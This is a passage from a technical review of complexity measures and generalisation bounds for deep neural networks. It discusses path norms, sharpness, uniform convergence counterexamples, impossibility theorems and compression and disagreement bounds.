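A network's predictions settle once it has fitted its training data, and ideally a measure of its complexity would too. In the Fashion-MNIST experiments, the ResNet-50 trained with SGD reached 100% training accuracy after about 27 passes through the data. Its path norm was about 500 and then slowly declined. With Adam at the same learning rate, the network took about 114 passes, and its path norm kept rising afterwards, climbing from about 0.01 to 1 over the run. The length of the weight vector and the distance from the starting weights also kept growing under Adam but stayed flat under SGD.

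Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam amplifies the growth of the scores after fitting. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio of the path norm to the margin also rose in the Adam run. Multiplying all the scores by a constant multiplies both quantities by that constant, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

Neyshabur and colleagues said a good measure should be lower for networks trained on real labels than for those trained on random ones. In Zhang and Louis's experiments, whether the path norm met this requirement depended on the learning rate. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm was between 10⁴ and 10⁵ and fell as more of the labels were randomised. At 0.1, it was close to zero and rose. With Adam, the trend reversed similarly between learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001.

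A PAC-Bayes measure that combines the length of the weight vector with the amount of noise the weights tolerate was much steadier under such changes. But with the architecture and training settings fixed, it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors were far apart. Compression-based PAC-Bayes bounds, the tightest available, also fell short, because most of their value came from the training error of the compressed network, while their complexity term stayed almost flat as the training set grew.

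### Two training schedules, one function

In all these comparisons the optimiser changes the learned function at least a little, so one could argue that the measure should change too. Zhang and Louis rule this out in one test, using networks with normalisation layers. The output of these networks stays the same if all the weights θ are multiplied by a positive number c.

For such a network, multiplying the weights by c divides the gradient g by c. If the learning rate η is also c² times as large, a gradient step gives

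cθ − c²η × (g/c) = c(θ − ηg),

which is c times the result of the original step. The two networks still compute the same function. Now take ordinary training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay λ. Each step shrinks the weights by the factor α = 1 − ηλ and subtracts the gradient:

θₜ₊₁ = αθₜ − ηg(θₜ).

Define rescaled weights φₜ = θₜ/αᵗ. Dividing the equation by αᵗ⁺¹ and using the rule for the gradient gives

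φₜ₊₁ = φₜ − (η/α^(2t+1)) g(φₜ).

Gradient descent without weight decay and with an exponentially growing learning rate produces the same function at every step as ordinary training with weight decay, but its weights are larger by a factor of 1/αᵗ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that factor is about 148 after 100,000 steps. In a network with three normalised layers, the product of the raw weights along each path is about three million times larger. Zhang and Louis prove the equivalence for SGD with momentum and for a range of growth rates, some of which keep part of the weight decay.

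In one experiment on a fully connected network trained on MNIST, raising the growth rate increased the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures by many orders of magnitude, while the test error stayed near 10%.

This settles the question for measures computed from raw weights in normalised networks. It is less informative about measures that correct for normalisation, such as those used by Jiang and colleagues. If the ResNet-50 path norms still included the raw scale of the weights, that scale may explain part of the difference between the SGD and Adam results.

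### How unstable is a typical comparison?

Striking examples may not be typical, so Zhang and Louis also defined a score. They took all pairs of runs with the same dataset and architecture whose test errors differ by at most one percentage point, and computed the median absolute difference in the logarithm of the measure. Raising e to this median gives the factor by which the measure typically differs between two such networks. The runs covered two datasets, three architectures, seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds.

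| Measure | Typical factor between equally good networks |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes measure with noise relative to weight size | 1.1 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| Length of the weight vector | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Frobenius distance from the starting weights | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 10²⁸ |

The path norm typically differs by a factor of three between networks that perform alike, which is still large but far below the factor of 17,000 in the MNIST experiment. The factor for the spectral product is enormous partly because of depth. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 it is about 10²³, which is what a threefold difference in each of 50 layers would produce.

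Zhang and Louis point out that a stable measure isn't necessarily a good one. The parameter count, for example, gets a perfect stability score because training can't change it.

They agree that a measure should respond to the optimiser, since optimisers affect generalisation, but ask that it respond in proportion to the change in test error. Several of the measures they tested still reversed their trends even when divided by the margin or measured from the starting weights.

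### Sharpness and complexity as a pair

Jiang and colleagues had also tested measures that combine a weight norm with sharpness in a fixed formula. These scored 0.36 and 0.40, and leaving out the norm made little difference. Cheng and colleagues suspected that the formula was the problem, and in June 2026 they tested the norm and sharpness as a pair without combining them.

Their main tool is the *contradiction rate*, the share of comparisons in which the network that is lower on both measures has the larger gap. Pairs in which neither network is lower on both do not count. Take these networks:

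| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 0.30 |
| B | 2 | 30 | 0.50 |
| C | 3 | 25 | 0.40 |
| D | 4 | 40 | 0.35 |

The pair B and C gives no prediction, because B is less sharp than C but more complex. The other five pairs do, and two of them wrongly predict that B and C each have a smaller generalisation gap than D. The contradiction rate is 2/5, or 40%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

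They also fitted a linear regression,

gap = b₀ + b₁ × sharpness + b₂ × complexity,

and reported R², the share of the variation in the gap that it explains. Both b₁ and b₂ should be positive. A low contradiction rate with a low R² suggests that the order is right but the relationship is not a straight line.

Cheng and colleagues paired four measures of sharpness with four of complexity. Three of the complexity measures use the weights: the length of the weight vector, the path norm and the product of spectral norms, with a root that adjusts the last two for depth. The fourth, the *function norm*, uses only the network's scores on a fixed set of inputs. It is the Frobenius norm of the scores after subtracting the mean score from each example's scores. The table gives contradiction rates, with R² in brackets, when sharpness is measured as the average rise in training loss after randomly changing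 each weight by about half its size.

| Complexity measure | ResNet18 | ResNet18, no batch norm | WideResNet, no batch norm | Four sets of networks pooled | Eight sets pooled, several optimisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function norm | 1.5% (0.95) | 1.5% (0.85) | 31.3% (0.32) | 2.1% (0.88) | 6.6% (0.32) |
| Length of the weight vector | 3.0% (0.98) | 3.4% (0.68) | 40.0% (0.01) | 29.9% (0.17) | 27.0% (0.14) |
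| Path norm | 8.6% (0.96) | 5.1% (0.68) | 41.9% (0.01) | 36.8% (0.10) | 25.8% (0.61) |
| Product of spectral norms | 14.0% (0.88) | 4.4% (0.66) | 38.5% (0.01) | 28.2% (0.12) | 19.6% (0.35) |

Within a single architecture trained by SGD with weight decay, the length of the weight vector predicted generalisation almost as well as the function norm, and sometimes better. For WideResNets with batch normalisation, it reached an R² of 0.95 when paired with sharpness in the worst direction, against 0.92 for the function norm. Pooling different architectures made all three weight-based measures less predictive, but not the function norm.

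Much of the success comes from the sharpness measure paired with the norm. For ResNet18 without batch normalisation, pairing the length of the weight vector with sharpness measured from infinitesimal weight changes gave a contradiction rate of 49.5%, which is no better than guessing. Pairing the same norm with sharpness measured from large changes gave 3.4%. For the ordinary ResNet18, the regression gave the product of spectral norms a negative coefficient, so at equal sharpness a larger product went with a smaller generalisation gap. Jiang and colleagues found the same wrong sign.

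Cheng and colleagues define the gap as test loss minus training loss, whereas Jiang and colleagues used error rates. This is another reason for caution about the function norm, which grows with the scale of the scores. The loss on confident mistakes also grows with that scale, so scale alone probably explains some of the agreement between the function norm and the gap. Whether the function norm would rank networks equally well by accuracy is an open question.

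None of the sixteen pairs worked for WideResNets without batch normalisation, where the lowest contradiction rate was 27.7%. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements would fix this or a third factor is missing.

One candidate for such a factor is the noise in the gradients. In *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) trained more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures. They tested a criterion from classical statistics, the trace of the product of the loss's inverse curvature matrix and the gradients' covariance matrix. A sharp direction adds little to this trace if the gradients hardly vary along it. The criterion tracked the generalisation gap well when the networks were close to the regime in which training barely changes the parameter Jacobian and the network behaves almost like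 a linear model. Outside that regime, the correlation disappeared.

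## Do norm-based bounds shrink as the training set grows?

Networks usually make fewer errors on new data when they have more training examples, so a bound that explains their test error should fall as the training set grows, ideally at the same rate. Bounds based on the parameter count do fall, because the count stays fixed while the number of examples n in the denominator grows. Norm-based bounds also have √n in the denominator, but they depend on the norms of the trained network, which may grow with n too.

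Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that norm-based bounds grew with the training set. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST subsets of different sizes, using one image per step. To make the networks comparable across sizes, they stopped training once 99% of the images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4. The product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, which is enough to turn a factor of 1/√n in a bound into √n. Bartlett and colleagues' bound and the 2017 PAC-Bayes bound, both measured from the starting weights, rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, using 16 times as many images would reduce the test error to about 30% of its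 value and increase the bounds by a factor of at least 6.6.

The result depends on how the network is trained. The table gives the growth rates in four settings.

| Setting | Bounds | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| One image per step | n^0.68 | n^(−0.43) |
| One image per step, median margin in the bound | n^0.48 | n^(−0.43) |
| 32 images per step | n^(−0.23) | n^(−0.44) |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^(−0.07) | n^(−0.35) |

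The larger margin in the second row, the median, does not make the bounds shrink, because it grew only like n^0.2. Using it also means counting half the training images as errors. With 32 images per step, the bounds do fall, but only about half as fast as the test error on a logarithmic scale. The bounds hardly change in the last row, which is the closest measurement to the setting of Lei and Xie's bound. That bound also has one hidden layer and uses the distance from the starting weights, but it measures that distance with a path norm.

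Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that the growth comes from noise in the updates. With the training set fixed at 16,384 images, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude. Two networks trained from the same starting weights on the same images, shown in a different order, also ended up farther apart as n grew. Yet the test error stayed the same along the straight line between the weights of two networks trained on different samples. Much of the movement that the norms measure therefore seems not to affect the test error.

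In Dziugaite and colleagues' experiments, however, most measures fell as the training set grew. In Zhang and Louis's audit, how the path norm changed with training set size depended on the optimiser.

### Bounding a whole class at once

Nagarajan and Kolter blame the method of proof as well as the norms. Nearly all the bounds in this literature rest on *uniform convergence*, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every network in a class has training error within some ε of its error on new data. A smaller class allows a smaller ε, and the smallest class that still works contains only the networks that training produces on typical training sets. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed examples in which even this class gives a nearly vacuous bound.

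The simplest is a linear classifier. Each input consists of a signal and a noise vector. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise vector has D coordinates, each drawn from a Gaussian with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. Gradient descent takes one step from zero weights. The weights on the signal become 2nu, and the weights on the noise become the sum of the n training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

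On a new input, the signal contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y to the score. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D), which is about 1 if D is 1,000 times n. The classifier therefore misclassifies about 4 in 100,000 new inputs. On a training example, the weights include the example's own noise, which adds about 32y and brings the score to about 36y.

Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while keeping the signals and labels, changes the scores to about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every example in this mirrored set wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the mirrored set is exactly as likely a training set as the original.

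This defeats uniform convergence as follows:

1. Pick any collection of typical training sets with a total probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is at most 1/4.
2. A random training set falls outside the collection with probability at most 1/4. So does its mirror image, because the two have the same distribution.
3. With near certainty, the classifier trained on the original set has a tiny test error and gets the whole mirrored set wrong.
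4. The probabilities of failure in steps 2 and 3 add up to less than 1, so for at least one training set nothing fails.
5. The classifier trained on that set is in the class, and the bound must also hold for it on the mirrored set. There its error is 100% and its test error is close to 0, so ε must be close to 1.

The bound fails because it must also hold for a classifier evaluated on a training set that would not have produced it, a pairing that never happens in practice. Excluding a fraction δ of training sets doesn't help, because each classifier has its own bad set and the same sets must be excluded for every classifier.

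The weight norm also grows with n in this example. The weight vector has a length of about 6√n, the inputs have a length of about 5.7, and the training margin is about 36. The standard bound for linear classifiers is therefore proportional to 5.7 × 6√n / (36√n), which is about 0.94 for any n.

For a neural network, Nagarajan and Kolter relied on an experiment. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the label was the sphere. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units learned the task well, and its test error fell like n^(−0.5) as the training set size n grew from 4,096 to 65,536. They then moved every training input to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified every point in this new set, although the set has the same distribution as the original. Its decision boundary bulged around each training input far enough to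 include the nearest point on the other sphere. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities around the training data.

The argument covers only networks trained without weight decay, and Nagarajan and Kolter accept that uniform convergence may still work with it. In the linear example, the signal weakens as n grows, so each sample size has a different data distribution. The theorem applies only to two-sided bounds. A one-sided bound would limit only how far the test error exceeds the training error, and the mirrored set doesn't rule one out because the error on that set is higher than the test error. But Nagarajan and Kolter show in an appendix that the existing tools, including PAC-Bayes bounds, are two-sided in effect. No one has proved that networks trained on real images have such mirrored sets.

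### Replies through a surrogate

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains why Nagarajan and Kolter's result is consistent with classical theory, which says that a class is learnable for classification only if uniform convergence holds for it. Learnability requires success on every data distribution, while Nagarajan and Kolter's examples concern one algorithm on one distribution.

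The main defence comes from Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*. They concede that uniform convergence fails for the trained predictor h and apply it to a similar but simpler predictor Q, the surrogate. The gap of h splits exactly into three parts:

gap of h = (test error of h − test error of Q) + (gap of Q) + (training error of Q − training error of h).

Only the middle part needs uniform convergence. In the linear example above, Q could be the classifier with its noise weights set to zero. It has few parameters, so its gap is easy to bound. Neither classifier makes any training errors, so the only other nonzero part is the error from the 4 in 100,000 inputs on which the noise outweighs the signal.

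Negrea and colleagues studied linear regression with more input variables than examples, where h is the smallest-norm solution that fits the noisy responses exactly. Any class that contains h with probability above 2/3 gives a uniform bound of more than 1.5 times the noise variance, although the test error of h approaches the noise variance under suitable conditions. Their surrogate for h is the smallest-norm fit to the same data with the noise removed, and its class does satisfy uniform convergence.

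The approach requires knowing a good surrogate, and nobody can fit a real data set with its label noise removed. Other arguments must also bound the first and third parts. In the regression case, the result is no tighter than the one Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler had already proved. Negrea and colleagues had originally claimed it under slightly weaker conditions, but after Tsigler pointed out an error they adopted the conditions of the earlier proof. Their reply shows that uniform convergence can be one step in an explanation of generalisation, but the argument does not extend to the norm-based bounds for trained networks, which apply uniform convergence to h directly.

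### When can any bound be tight?

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved a broader result in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. If the class of networks is rich enough compared with the data, no formula that uses only the trained network and its training set can come close to the true test error for every algorithm and every data distribution.

Suppose that the class can label d inputs in every possible way, and that training uses at most d/2 of them. One algorithm fits the training labels and in effect guesses the rest, so it gets about half of the unseen inputs wrong and has a test error of at least about 1/4. Another algorithm ignores the data and always returns one fixed labelling, which happens to be correct, so its test error is 0. In both cases the formula receives a labelling that agrees perfectly with the training set, and this input does not reveal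 which algorithm produced it. An estimate of 1/8 is off by about 1/8 in both cases, and any other value is worse in one of them. The theorem shows that this failure affects roughly half of all combinations of algorithm and distribution in this setting.

A formula that also takes the algorithm into account can do better, but Gastpar and colleagues found a trade-off between how well an algorithm learns certain functions and how well its error can be estimated. One example uses functions that multiply d input numbers by fixed coefficients, add them up and return the remainder after division by 11. Two different functions of this kind agree on only 1/11 of all inputs, so a learned function has an error of either 0 or 10/11. Suppose an algorithm favours a certain subset of these functions and learns that subset well. With fewer than d examples, the training set is often too small to show whether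 the true function is in the subset. No formula then comes within about 0.45 of the true error more than 60% of the time, whereas guessing 0 or 10/11 at random succeeds half the time.

Nagarajan and Kolter rule out one method of proof, even for a single distribution. Gastpar and colleagues rule out every method, but only for bounds that must be tight across a family of distributions, including ones where the labels are arbitrary, unlike those of photographs. They acknowledge that people may reasonably dispute which published bounds their theorems cover, and whether this kind of tightness matters when anyone can compute a bound for a given network and see how loose it is. They advise stating which distributions or algorithms a proposed bound is meant for.

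*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which tight bounds exist and conditions under which they don't. Algorithms whose inductive biases make them unstable have no tight bounds. One theorem covers an algorithm that always picks a function from a certain set if one fits the data. When the number of examples is at most √d/10, any estimate of this algorithm's test error is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6. An algorithm does have a tight bound if its loss changes little when several training examples are removed. The paper leaves open what happens when the number of examples lies between √d and d. None of these conditions involves a weight norm.

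### Which norm, and which solution

Linear regression shows why one norm can level off with more data while another keeps growing. Define the r-norm of a weight vector as

( Σ |wⱼ|^r )^(1/r),

so that r = 2 gives the ordinary length. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression*, assume that training picks the solution with the smallest p-norm among all those that fit the data exactly, for some p between 1 and 2. They then ask how its r-norm changes with n, for r between 1 and p.

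A rough version of the calculation needs only a few steps. Suppose that a few inputs matter and the rest are irrelevant. Added up over n examples, the correlation between a relevant input and the response grows like n, while chance correlations grow like √n. The solution's weights are proportional to these correlations raised to the power 1/(p − 1). Relative to a relevant weight, each irrelevant weight therefore shrinks like n^(−1/(2(p−1))). If the number of irrelevant inputs grows in proportion to n, their joint contribution to the r-norm scales like

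n^(1/r − 1/(2(p−1))).

As the training set size n increases, the norm levels off if r is above 2(p − 1) and grows if r is below this threshold. For r = 1.1, the norm levels off when p = 1.1, where the threshold is 0.2, but grows like n^0.35 when p = 1.9, where the threshold is 1.8.

These rates apply only once the training set is large enough for the relevant inputs to dominate. Before that, the norms in the experiments grew roughly like √n. With 50,000 inputs, one of them relevant, and p = 1.5, the switch to these rates came at about 1,400 examples. The growth in the formula also depends on the number of inputs rising with n. If that number stays fixed, the irrelevant part shrinks by the same calculation.

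In experiments with 500 or 5,000 relevant inputs and p = 1.5 or 1.9, the test error fell steadily while the p-norm gradually rose, so a growing norm does not always indicate a worse fit.

In practice nobody chooses p, because the training method determines the solution. Zhang and Louis illustrate this with diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights that multiply together. Small starting weights act like a p near 1 and large ones like a p near 2. With noisy labels, the learning rate also mattered. At the highest noise level, the 1.1-norm grew throughout with a rate of 0.1, but with a rate of 0.001 it rose and then fell back towards a plateau. In their audit of complexity measures, Zhang and Louis link the theorem to the path norm of a ResNet-50, but this is only an analogy, since the theorem assumes a linear model, Gaussian inputs, the squared loss and an exact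 fit.

### Growth as a measure of progress

D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2025), in *Implicit Bias Produces Neural Scaling Laws in Learning Curves*, use the growth of a norm instead of trying to avoid it. They trained convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers on different-sized subsets of image datasets, mostly without weight decay, and plotted test error against the spectral complexity C from Bartlett and colleagues' bound rather than against training time.

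Early in training, the curves for all training set sizes fell along the same line, roughly like C^(−a). Each curve then left the line and reached its lowest error at a value of C that grew with the training set size n, roughly like n^b, so the lowest test error should fall like n^(−ab). The table compares ab with the exponent fitted directly to the lowest errors, with D'Amico and colleagues' uncertainty estimates in brackets.

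| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.60 vs 0.55 (0.09) | 0.28 vs 0.25 (0.07) | 0.16 vs 0.16 (0.03) |
| ResNet | 0.57 vs 0.69 (0.08) | 0.54 vs 0.56 (0.04) | 0.31 vs 0.37 (0.03) |
| Vision transformer | 0.47 vs 0.54 (0.03) | 0.23 vs 0.21 (0.03) | 0.14 vs 0.12 (0.04) |

They describe all nine pairs as compatible. Six agree within the stated uncertainty, but the ResNet on CIFAR-100 and the transformer on MNIST differ by at least twice that amount. Calling the exponents "predicted" also overstates the method, because finding b requires training at many sizes until the test error reaches its minimum, and by then the exponent can be read off directly. The comparison instead checks that the curves share one shape. This check is still informative, because four other norms gave products that did not match the measured exponents. Replacing Adam with SGD changed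 a and b but not their product.

In Bartlett and colleagues' bound, a larger C means a weaker guarantee, but in these experiments C rose as test error fell, both early in each run and as the training set grew. Here C tracks how much the network has learned, so it makes sense that C grows with n. The evidence covers only image classification with networks of fixed size, and D'Amico and colleagues found no such laws for a single-layer network trained on the squared error.

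### Tight bounds without norms

Compression bounds give useful values without weight norms, by counting networks instead. A code of L bits can describe at most 2^L networks, so if a trained network fits into L bits, its test error exceeds its training error by at most about √(L log 2 / (2n)). For 10,000 bits and 50,000 examples this is 0.26. To keep L small, Lotfi and colleagues (2022) train only along a limited number of directions in weight space and round the result to a few distinct values.

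This penalty does shrink with more data, roughly as 1/√n, because the divergence that replaces L log 2 stayed nearly constant in Zhang and Louis's audit. But most of the bound's numerical value came from the compressed network's training error, which rose with n until it closely matched that network's test error. The bound is a valid guarantee for the compressed network, but it cannot explain why the original network, with almost no training error, does well on new data.

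Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, extend such guarantees to the original network. Wherever the original is wrong and a surrogate is right, the two must disagree, so

test error of the original ≤ test error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement.

The surrogate is a model that has a tight bound, for example because it is compressed or a small subset of the training examples determines it. Measuring how often the surrogate and the original model disagree takes new inputs but no labels. If the surrogate's error is at most 5% and the two models disagree on at most 3% of inputs, the original's error is at most 8%. In his 2021 thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan had also turned from uniform convergence to estimating test error from unlabelled data.

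Bazinet and colleagues applied the method to a convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2 on Amazon reviews. Their guarantees were much tighter than norm-based bounds, the other main kind of bound that can be computed for an unmodified network. The split resembles that of Negrea and colleagues, but Bazinet and colleagues measure the difference between the two models instead of deriving it.

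The bound depends on the original network only through its predictions, so it holds for any architecture and any training method, but it does not explain why the network agrees with a simple model. The limit that Gastpar and colleagues proved also applies to it. If the labels were arbitrary, a network could have the right answer for every input while no certified surrogate closely matched its predictions, and the bound would be valid but loose.
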